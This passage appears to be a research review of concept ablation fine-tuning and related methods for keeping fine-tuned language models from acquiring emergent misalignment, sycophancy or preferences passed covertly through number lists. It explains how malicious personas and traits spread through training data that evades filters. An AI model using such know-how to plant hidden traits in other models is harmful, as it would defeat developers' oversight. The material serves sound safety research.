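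The developers left open why the models differed. If the preventative-steering explanation is right, zeroing should push towards misalignment in the model where changed activations were enough, but not in the other. A researcher could test this without any training by projecting the directions out of each original model and seeing whether its answers get worse. That test could miss a small push, though. In Nadaf's steering experiment, a shift of 15% of the typical activation length produced 0.3% misaligned answers, while a shift of 30% produced 45.4%. Directly measuring the sign and size of the components along these directions would be more sensitive.

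Blocking the gradient alone failed in a separate experiment. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly evil answers and edited the gradient, but not the activations, at every layer and token. They measured the result by a judge's average score for evil, from 0 to 100.

| Edit to the gradient along the evil direction | Evil score after one pass through the data |
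|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to push away from evil | 0.5 |
| Forced to push towards evil | 96.1 |

The same edits along a random direction made almost no difference. So the gradient along the evil direction can strongly affect the trait, but just removing it didn't stop the model from becoming evil.

A model can learn a trait even when the gradient has no component along the trait's direction, v, because the network's layers interact. Training may strengthen another signal that reduces the loss, and if a later layer converts part of that signal into v, the amount of v rises too. The model can also represent the trait along unblocked directions. Blocking only the gradient leaves the increase in v available to later layers, whereas full CAFT removes it at the chosen layers during training, so later layers cannot learn to depend on it.

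The difference in training data probably matters too. Grant and colleagues trained on answers that were themselves evil, so the model could hardly fit them without acquiring some form of the trait. The CAFT experiments included insecure code, which a model can learn to write without becoming malicious towards users. They also blocked several principal components, whereas Grant and colleagues blocked a single difference-of-means direction. Blocking the gradient may therefore be enough when the model can fit the data without the concept and the blocked directions cover the concept well, and may fail otherwise.

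Grant and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which helps show how changed activations can protect a model. Before training, they measured the cosine between the evil direction and the direction in which training would push the activations. It was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with the evil vector added, so adding the vector turned a push towards evil into a push away from it. When they removed this push from the gradient, the evil score after steered training rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still less than half of the 90.0 reached without steering.

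That last combination resembles CAFT on a model whose activations start out negative along the direction, because in both cases the activations move towards the trait and the gradient along the direction is zero. It suggests that supplying the concept can protect a model even when the gradient can't train the model to counteract it. But this is only an analogy, because the researchers added a fixed vector at one layer and removed the gradient at every layer, while CAFT adds a different amount to each activation and removes the gradient only where it projects.

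Replacing the component with its average usually disturbs the model less than setting it to zero, but in a model where zeroing works as preventative steering, using the average could remove much of the protection. A developer who switches between the two should measure misalignment again, even though both block the same gradient.

### Why filtering the weight updates does not work

It might seem simpler to leave the activations alone and stop the weights from learning anything along the unwanted directions. Nadaf tried this with the persona subspace that had worked when he projected it out of the activations. He trained LoRA adapters on the matrices that write to the residual stream and filtered each update to remove its part along the subspace:

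∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

Here B is the adapter matrix that determines which directions the update writes to, and U contains the persona directions from all three layers, at most 12 in total. The filter had almost no effect on broad misalignment, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without. The model also learned the narrow task about as well with the filter, giving in-character bad advice in its own domain 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% without.

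Projecting the same persona subspace out of the activations reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. The activation runs trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix and the weight runs on only two, but this is unlikely to explain the different results, because the untreated models in the two experiments were about equally misaligned.

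The algebra explains most of it. Suppose a matrix W reads a signal z and writes Wz to the residual stream, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW. As *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows, projecting directions out of the output is equivalent to projecting them out of the matrix that writes it. The output under each method is therefore

activation projection: (I − VVᵀ)(W + ΔW)z

filtered weight updates: (W + (I − VVᵀ)ΔW)z

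The difference is VVᵀWz, the part of the original weights' output that lies along the unwanted directions. Filtering the updates leaves this part in place, and fine-tuning can increase it without changing W. Suppose W outputs 2v for every unit of z. If training changes the earlier layers so that z rises from 1 to 3, the component along v rises from 2 to 6. The filter removes nothing because W has not changed. An activation projection would remove the component whether z is 1 or 3.

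A layer also controls only part of the residual stream. If its input is x and it computes F(x), the stream afterwards contains x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing the layer's weights affects only F(x), while an intervention on the activations affects the whole sum. Projecting the unwanted directions out of the activations therefore removes any component x already had along them, but filtering the layer's weight updates does not.

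Blocking the gradient in the activations, which worked in one of the two models that CAFT's developers tested, differs from filtering weight updates for every matrix except the last one before the projection. The gradient for that last matrix is gzᵀ, and projecting it gives (Pg)zᵀ, the same result as projecting g first. For earlier matrices, projecting g removes the push towards v before it reaches them, so they get no signal to raise v through later layers. Filtering each matrix's update only stops that matrix from writing along v itself, so in the example above, the earlier layers would still get the signal to raise z. Nadaf's result therefore doesn't contradict the developers' finding.

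Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which kept only the part of each update that lay along the persona directions. This should have preserved the misalignment if it came mainly from weight updates writing directly to those directions, but misalignment fell to 11.5%. That is still a lot for updates confined to at most 12 of 5,120 output dimensions, so the directions matter for writing as well as reading. The model also learned less of the narrow task, with in-character answers at 50.7%, so some of the fall in misalignment may come from weaker learning in general.

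To stop a model from using a concept it already has, it is better to constrain its activations during training than to constrain only the weight updates. Most models probably have weights that produce some version of a malicious character before fine-tuning. Keeping the updates out of the concept's directions doesn't stop the model from using those existing weights more.

### Whether the unwanted concept is a shortcut

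Drake and Eberstadt propose that ordinary fine-tuning strengthens the misaligned persona because doing so helps lower the loss. A model that already represents a careless or malicious author can make insecure code more likely by strengthening that representation. If fine-tuning has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, this is an easy way to fit the examples, but it also makes the model misaligned more generally. With the persona removed, the model should have to learn the narrow task some other way.

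This would explain why low-rank LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning hardly did. Drake and Eberstadt argue that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the code directly. They also argue that the result depends on how close the data already are to general misalignment. Bad medical advice is close enough that even full fine-tuning on it made the same model misaligned, but insecure code is further away.

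They tested the account by measuring how the training loss changes when the persona vector is added to the activations. If ε is the amount of the vector v added at every token, the slope is

dL/dε = Σₜ gₜ · v

where gₜ is the gradient at token t. A negative slope means that a little more of the persona would lower the loss. For the original 32-billion-parameter model, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction of the same size. After full fine-tuning on the same data it was only about −0.004, which suggests that the model no longer had any use for the persona.

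The slope on secure code was also negative, at −0.37, so about 70% of the apparent benefit is unrelated to security holes. The vector may partly reflect a general shift away from the model's usual assistant style, which would make many kinds of training text more likely. Nadaf found something similar when he measured the cosine between the first training step on various datasets and the direction in weight space that most increases a preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code but 0.024 for harmless chat, so a push towards misalignment at the start of training is not specific to harmful data.

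Full fine-tuning could also have given a small final slope if the model had first adopted the persona and then suppressed it. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this by testing the model throughout training. Broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67. They also kept only the largest components of the final weight change, in case smaller ones masked an earlier move towards the persona. The change still pointed away from the persona however many components they kept. This supports the view that the model learned to write insecure code under full fine-tuning without adopting the persona.

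Full fine-tuning changes the weights more than LoRA does, but this was not enough to explain why it avoids misalignment. When a penalty kept the weights close to their original values during full fine-tuning, misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%. The strongest penalty clearly affected learning, since it also reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero. These results come from single runs on one dataset.

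The most direct test of the account is a version of CAFT. Drake and Eberstadt projected a single persona direction out of a band of late layers while they trained LoRA adapters on insecure code, then turned the projection off. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction instead. This is good evidence that the persona direction contributes to misalignment, but it comes from one training run per condition, and about a third of the misalignment remained.

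There is less evidence that the model then learned to write insecure code in another way. Of its coherent code, 8.0% was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the model trained with a random direction removed. Drake and Eberstadt conclude from this that the model retained the narrow skill. But the rate after ordinary LoRA training was about 28%, so both projections may have removed much of the skill, and these figures don't show that the model built a replacement for the shortcut.

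The slope may also help to predict which datasets cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt measured its size after full fine-tuning on four datasets:

| Training data | Size of the loss slope | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The four datasets are in the same order in both columns. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is suggestive but far from conclusive. The measurement also comes after training, when a developer could test the model's behaviour directly.

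A slope measured before training would be more useful, but it can miss traits the model later learns. Grant and colleagues found that training initially pushed the model towards the trait in most of the cases they examined, as the shortcut account predicts. The exception was sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, where the gradient at first pointed very slightly away from the trait, yet the model became strongly sycophantic, with a score of 94.1. In Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-parameter model, too, the persona was barely relevant to the loss on bad medical advice, but training on that advice still made the model broadly misaligned. They suggest that the model reached misalignment directly, without using the persona as a shortcut. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because cases with a large slope can be attributed to the shortcut and the rest to another route.

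The slope also describes only the effect of small changes in steering strength. On the evil training data, Grant and colleagues found that adding a small amount of the evil vector lowered the loss, and that the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. At a strength of 2, the average loss was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without steering, but the vector protected the model much better than at lower strengths. Supplying the concept therefore does more than make the training examples easier to predict. Part of its effect may come from giving the model more of the trait than the training examples contain, so that training pushes the model away from the trait.

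Drake and Eberstadt expect removing the persona to work for insecure code, where the persona is a shortcut, but think it might backfire for openly harmful advice, where the persona may be part of the solution to the training task. They base this warning mainly on a 7-billion-parameter model that became more misaligned when they steered it away from the persona during training on bad medical advice. This doesn't show that CAFT would backfire, because steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push the persona component far below zero, while CAFT's projection sets it to zero. Nadaf cites their ablation result on bad medical advice as evidence that projection during training works there too, but they ran that ablation after training, so it doesn't show whether CAFT would work either.

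Nadaf's own experiment is a better test, because he projected out the persona while training on risky financial advice. Broad misalignment fell to zero instead of rising. The narrow behaviour also disappeared, as in-character financial answers fell from 90.2% to zero. The shortcut account can explain this if giving reckless advice is itself part of the persona. In that case, with the persona projected out, the model had no other way to fit the data that would still work once the projection was removed.

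The collapse of the narrow task is hard to interpret for two reasons. Nadaf scored the task with the same alignment judge that he used for broad misalignment, so any treatment that made all the model's answers well aligned would have reduced the narrow-task score to zero. He also tested the model only with the projection off. The model may never have learned to give reckless advice, or it may have learned to do so only when the persona directions were removed, in which case restoring them would change its behaviour. The random-subspace control doesn't rule out the second possibility, because removing a random subspace probably creates a smaller difference between training and use.

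Testing the trained model with the projection on and off would help to separate these explanations. If it gave reckless financial advice only with the projection on, training had taught it the task in a form that depends on those directions being removed. If it gave sound advice either way, the projection had probably prevented the model from learning the task. Nadaf also notes that he did not test whether the model could still portray a bad character on request. That test matters to developers who want a model that can write a villain or recognise harmful advice, since removing the persona may also remove some of the model's ability to represent one.

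## Removing a misleading cue that runs through all the training data

In the example of the professors and nurses, it is impossible to tell from the training data whether a classifier uses the job descriptions or the pronouns, and more data of the same kind would not help. The usual remedies for biased data don't work here either, because they give extra weight to examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, and this data has none. The developer has to supply the missing information, which CAFT does by deleting the cue from the activations during training. Another approach leaves the cue in place and penalises the model for using it, which has worked better in some image experiments.

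### Two tests on language models

Casademunt and colleagues tested an early version of their method, which ablates sparse-autoencoder features, on two tasks where several rules fit the training data. In the gender task, ablation completely removed the false correlation, and the model performed well on data unlike its training set.

Gender may be an unusually easy cue to remove, because words such as "he" and "she" reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post about the earlier SHIFT procedure, argues that removing gender bias from a classifier of biographies is too simple a test to validate the procedure. Features that respond only to particular words may be enough to pass the test.

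The second task pairs multiple-choice questions, and the model has to learn to answer the intended one and ignore the other. In the training data, both questions presumably have the same correct letter, so the model is right whichever one it answers. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 settings according to the archived abstract, but Casademunt and colleagues give 12 of 16 on the conference website. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a version for another workshop, reports 13 successes in 17 cases over both tasks, which fits 12 of 16 plus a success on the gender task. The method did significantly better than ablating random features.

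The cause of these failures is uncertain, but the autoencoder may have lacked separate features for the two questions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, notes that precise removal of a false correlation depends on having distinct features for the cue and the task. If both questions used the same features, ablation could not remove the cue without damaging the intended skill.

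Another possibility is that the researchers chose the wrong features. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features for artefacts in medical records improved a model's predictions of patient deaths, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that ablating features chosen for their correlation with a demographic group affected bias differently from ablating features chosen for their contribution to the model's answer.

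The errors could help distinguish these explanations. A model has kept the cue if it answers the wrong question, but has probably lost something it needed if it answers neither question well.

### Representing a cue and relying on it

A model represents a concept if a classifier can read the concept from its activations. It relies on the concept if changing only that concept would change its output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this distinction. In the paper's example, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on it.

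They add a penalty on reliance to the ordinary task loss R. Let z be the activation at a chosen layer, v the cue's direction, and s(z) a single score that the rest of the model computes from z, such as its score for one class. The training loss becomes

L = R + λ · average of ν(z, v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ν measures how much the score depends on v. Three of the measures they tried are

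gradient: ν = ∇s(z) · v

gradient × input: ν = (∇s(z) · v)(z · v)

shuffle: ν = s(z with another example's component along v) − s(z)

If the score is linear, s(z) = w · z + b, each squared penalty averages to a positive constant times (w · v)². This average is zero exactly when w is perpendicular to v. Fel and colleagues prove that, for fixed activations, if some solution that doesn't use the cue fits the training data as well as any other solution, a penalty of any strength above zero selects such a solution.

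Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, −3) as before, and let w = (0.8, −0.6). The activation has a component of −1.8 along v, so the model represents the cue, and the score is 2.6. Deleting the component changes the activation to (2.08, −1.56) but leaves the score at 2.6 because w · v is zero, so the model doesn't rely on the cue.

CAFT blocks the representation during training so that the model learns to rely on other features. The projection leaves the model's response to v largely unchanged, so any earlier reliance on v returns when the developer switches the projection off. CAFT can therefore stop a model from learning a new bias, but it is poorly suited to removing one the model already has. The penalty also acts on existing reliance, because it pushes w · v towards zero whatever its starting value.

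Penalising a model's reliance on a concept is better than deleting the concept's representation when the model needs the concept for something else. For example, a model has to recognise harm to refuse harmful requests. The penalty is also better when a developer wants to monitor the concept in the activations. But it requires a score, such as a class score or the margin by which the model scores one answer above another (Fel and colleagues use this margin against sycophancy learned from preference data). Emergent misalignment appears in open-ended answers to unrelated questions, where no single score is an obvious choice. Deletion is better when the activations go to someone who should not be able to recover the concept, but then it has to be permanent and has to stop nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones from recovering it.

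### Birds on matching backgrounds

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. They scored each method by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that uses only the background scores zero on this measure, even though it classifies half the test images correctly.

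They estimated the background direction from 64 additional birds, each shown on both backgrounds, by taking the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds. This required no bird labels, but it did require images in which the background varied independently of the bird, which the training set lacked. The method therefore still needs some balanced data, but much less than a balanced training set would contain.

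They first froze the image model, DINOv2, and trained only a classifier on its output. The penalties reached more than 94% worst-group accuracy. Plain projection, LEACE and the repeated projection of Ravfogel and colleagues did about as well, although these methods, unlike the penalties, made the background unreadable along its original direction. The choice of method therefore hardly matters when the activations cannot change.

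The differences appeared when the researchers trained the whole model. Worst-group accuracy was 93% to 97.7% with a penalty at the last layer, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training. With a penalty at layer 9, it was 85.9% to 93.8%, and the penalties outperformed all three deletion methods. The penalties also kept the background readable along its original direction, with an AUC of at least 0.98, whereas the deletion methods reduced the AUC to about chance.

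However, penalizing reliance on the background doesn't always preserve the model's representation of it. The gradient × input measure contains the factor z · v, so the model can lower the penalty by no longer encoding the background. This happened at the last layer, where the most accurate penalties made the background about as hard to read as the deletion methods did. Treating z · v as a constant during backpropagation removes this incentive.

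The model could also encode the background in a different direction from the one being penalized, so Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction during training. When they did this every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the model had time to start using the background again between them. CAFT keeps its directions fixed, so a model may also have time to encode the unwanted concept in other directions during a long training run.

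The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty in the frozen model. In one comparison, using the difference of means gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while using a trained classifier's direction gave about 80%. A classifier is trained to find the direction that best detects the cue. If the activations have covariance Σ and the cue moves them along v, that direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, which can point well away from v. Projecting it out may therefore remove very little of the cue. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues projected out such a detection direction and found that another linear classifier could still recover the concept perfectly. For the same reason, they recommend using a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions rather than its encoder directions.

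### How the background survives deletion

LEACE makes the groups' averages equal, but two groups with the same average can still differ in how their coordinates vary together. Suppose b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and c is some other feature that is equally often 1 and −1 on either background. Let the model store the pair (c, bc):

| Background | Activations | Average | Product of the coordinates |
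|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Land | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

No straight line separates water from land here, and LEACE removes nothing because the two backgrounds already have the same mean. A quadratic classifier, which can multiply coordinates, still identifies the background every time, because the covariance between the coordinates is 1 for water and −1 for land.

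Later layers can turn this back into a form that a linear classifier can use. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Adding ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) gives |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for water and 0 for land.

After Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9, the original direction detected the background with an AUC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear classifier scored 0.59, but a nonlinear classifier scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear classifiers could detect the background again. The rest of the model could therefore still use it, which probably helps explain why deletion did worse than the penalties at layer 9. At the last layer, the nonlinear classifier failed along with the linear one.

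CAFT usually acts on middle layers, and the many nonlinear layers after them could also rebuild a deleted concept. The bird experiment doesn't show that this happens in language models, because they often have an easier way to fit the data.

### Cues that nobody has named

All these methods need a direction for the cue, and a developer may not know what the cue is. Fel and colleagues studied this problem with chest X-rays. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, which is easy to see on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. They trained on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. When the drain direction came from labelled images, both the penalties and the deletion methods closed most of the gap.

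The researchers then had a language model look for the cue. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the image model's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. For each feature, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated it most and had it rate how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. Even when the prompt didn't mention drains, Claude picked out features for drains, as well as for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When the researchers used these features to build an eight-dimensional subspace, several penalties did as well as or better than training on balanced data.

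The difference may mean little, because each test group had only 25 patients and one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The procedure also used some information about drains, because the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing which patients have a drain.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the cue in the weights instead. They treat emergent misalignment as a case of this problem, because every insecure-code example carries the same malicious persona. They argue that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction each time, while the coding task spreads its effect over many kinds of flaw, so the largest component of the total weight change should be the persona. A simple task, however, could itself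 produce the largest component.

Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and finds the leading pair of singular vectors, u and v, of the change to each weight matrix. It then starts again from the original model and removes that component from each gradient G:

G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

This leaves the model's existing representation alone and tries to stop training from adding new reliance on it. On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, they report these results, with CAFT's figures taken from Casademunt and colleagues' 2025 paper:

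| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse-autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time on this test, so CAFT preserved most, but not all, of the narrow skill. GRASP did better on both measures after three passes, though differences in the training setup could explain some of its lead.

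Their own comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice was less one-sided. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions cut misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3%, and GRASP cut it to 0.5%. But the CAFT version followed the style of the medical training data more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against GRASP's 2.28. When the training data was politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, GRASP removed more than half of the resulting shift in the model's political answers, while the CAFT version removed about a tenth.

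GRASP's success qualifies Nadaf's finding that filtering weight updates had almost no effect. Nadaf derived his directions from prompts and stopped only two kinds of matrix from writing along them. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes of a model that has already become misaligned, and applies them at every matrix it trains. Filtering may work if it targets the changes training would otherwise make.

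The source of the directions also affected how long the protection lasted. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues filtered the gradients with a difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% from ordinary training.

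## What the method can and cannot stop in preference transfer

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's preferences along with its skills. Researchers call this subliminal learning when the training data have nothing to do with the preference. There seems to be no published test of CAFT on this problem. Experiments that remove the relevant direction before or after training suggest that CAFT could reduce the transfer of a preference the developer can name, but it offers little protection against preferences nobody has thought to look for.

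### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They threw out every answer that broke a strict numerical format, so no word about owls could get through. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The resulting student favoured owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on lists from a teacher with no such instruction. The same thing happened with other animals, with trees and with misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

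Filtering the data more carefully did not stop the transfer. In the misalignment experiment, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the misalignment still passed to the student. It also passed when the data were reasoning about maths problems and the researchers kept only correct solutions that looked aligned. Neither language model classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, reliably found the trait in the data.

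Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, show why lists that look random can still carry a signal. For an answer r to a prompt p, they define the preference gap as

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait instruction, p) − log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

using the average over several neutral instructions for the second term. The average of G over the answers the teacher actually writes is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's answers at all.

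Suppose a neutral teacher picks between two numbers with equal probability, while a teacher that loves owls picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The owl-loving teacher's picks are more probable under its own distribution than under the neutral one by an average log-probability gap of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02 per pick. One pick reveals almost nothing about which teacher made it, and 40% of the owl-loving teacher's picks are more likely under the neutral teacher. But over 10,000 lists with ten such picks each, the gap adds up to about 2,000. A filter that looks for suspicious examples won't find any, because the preference only makes some ordinary numbers appear slightly more often.

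In some models, number frequencies alone account for much of the transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher began a list with it. In three versions of the small model Pythia-160M, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models with about a billion parameters, only 5 to 36% remained, and earlier work on instruction-tuned models found that similar changes removed most of the effect. The order and context of the numbers therefore often matter too.

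Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found that lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. They also proved that, with shared starting weights, a sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that transfer can occur without shared starting weights but is usually much weaker. When both models were the same, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. If a suitable teacher exists in another model family, using it is therefore an easy way to avoid most of this transfer.

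### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that numbers can carry a liking for owls because the instruction to like owls acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. That vector makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also affects unrelated outputs, including which numbers the teacher picks. Filtering removes the talk of owls but leaves these side effects. By learning to imitate them, the student comes to add a similar vector to its own activations, so it likes owls too.

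They define the two vectors as

v_teacher = average of h_original(trait instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)

v_student = average of h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)

where x runs over the training prompts and h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's answer. The first vector measures what the instruction does to the original model, and the second measures what fine-tuning did to the student. As training went on, the student's shift became steadily more aligned with v_teacher. In students trained on neutral lists, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

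The researchers then kept the teacher's instruction but ablated v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists. Students trained on these lists acquired almost none of the preference. The researchers also took a student that had already learned the preference and, at one layer, replaced the component of its activations along v_student with the component the original model would have had. This removed more than half of the preference. They avoided setting the component to zero because that could push the activations outside their normal range.

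The vector therefore explains much of the preference transfer, but not all of it. Adding v_student to the original Qwen model also did not fully reproduce the preference for cats that the student gained from fine-tuning.

Blank and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. The training data push the activations along v_teacher slightly but consistently. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the updates, so this push has little effect. Full fine-tuning did not raise the preference in any of the three models they tried.

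Other researchers dispute both conditions. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a trained vector to its activations instead of using an instruction. The preference then passed to students under full fine-tuning, and also under plain gradient descent after the researchers searched for suitable settings. Tang and colleagues combined the two in Pythia-160M and still saw transfer, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Neither choice reliably prevents transfer.

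### Ablating the direction while the student trains

One removal test changes the teacher before it generates the data, and the other changes the student after training. CAFT changes the student's activations during training, so its effect here has to be inferred from these two tests.

CAFT should help because it removes the part of the gradient along the ablated direction, and in these experiments a small push along v_teacher seems to install most of the preference. As with insecure code, the student can also fit the data without the unwanted trait, in this case by learning directly that some numbers are slightly more common. The developer loses nothing of value if the student doesn't learn the teacher's odd habits with numbers.

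However, CAFT would probably not match the near-total success of the first test. Ablating v_teacher during data generation removed the signal from the lists, whereas CAFT leaves the lists unchanged and the student still has to fit them. The second test left up to half of the preference in place, presumably in other directions or at other layers. Projecting out one direction could leave at least as much, and the student might then learn more of the preference in those other places. But CAFT can act at several layers throughout training, while the researchers reset the component at only one layer.

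The choice of layers may matter a lot. Morgulis and Hewitt varied the layers at which they added the vector to the teacher and found that the student's activations shifted most at roughly the same layers. A developer should therefore project at the layers where the teacher's activations differ most from the original model's. If the developer knows the teacher's instruction, it can compute v_teacher from the original model before training a student. If the teacher acquired its preference through fine-tuning, the developer can compare the teacher's activations with the original model's, if it has access to both.

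The closest published test is by Liu and colleagues, who also control a known trait throughout the student's training but do so through its outputs. They prepare a fixed set of questions and answers, record the log-probability ℓ that the model gives each answer, and find weights w for which the sum w · ℓ separates a model with the trait from a neutral one. The student's drift is then

δ = w · (ℓ_now − ℓ_start)

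and training adds the penalty

λ [max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

This is zero while the drift stays between two limits, so inside that range the student trains normally. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with number lists as the training data, they report these average rates:

| Trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
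| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The rates for animals after ordinary training varied greatly between runs (the standard deviation for tigers was 25.9 points), so the exact size of each reduction is uncertain. The penalty barely reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered a Llama model's accuracy by about four points in the animal experiments.

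The last row is the most relevant to CAFT. The penalty held the measured drift towards malice at 0.00 on average, yet 6.4% of the student's answers were still malicious, so about a fifth of the effect remained. Ablating a single malice direction from the activations could similarly leave part of the effect in place.

Liu and colleagues also tried correcting each weight update so that it would not increase the drift. This reduced transfer in all four model-trait combinations where ordinary training had caused it. Unlike Nadaf's filter on weight updates, this correction uses the gradient of the drift through the whole model, so it also covers weights that raise the trait indirectly.

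### Sycophancy from a whole preference dataset

Developers often end a model's training with pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this training can make a model sycophantic even if no pair contains sycophancy (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

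The researchers studied OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on multiple-choice questions after the user objected with something like "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Across 1,000 questions and 11 different objections, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

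Most of the increase came from the half of the data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, but this difference hardly appears in the dataset. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, and none of them contains sycophantic agreement.

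The form of the DPO objective helps to explain the result. DPO implicitly gives each answer y the reward

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO and β is a constant. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). The student therefore learns whatever makes C different from R, including habits that none of the pairs shows directly.

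To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models using other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates. For the original pair, the logarithm is ln 22.5, or about 3.1, and the student's rate was 35%. Swapping the labels changes the logarithm to −3.1, and the student's rate was then 0.6%.

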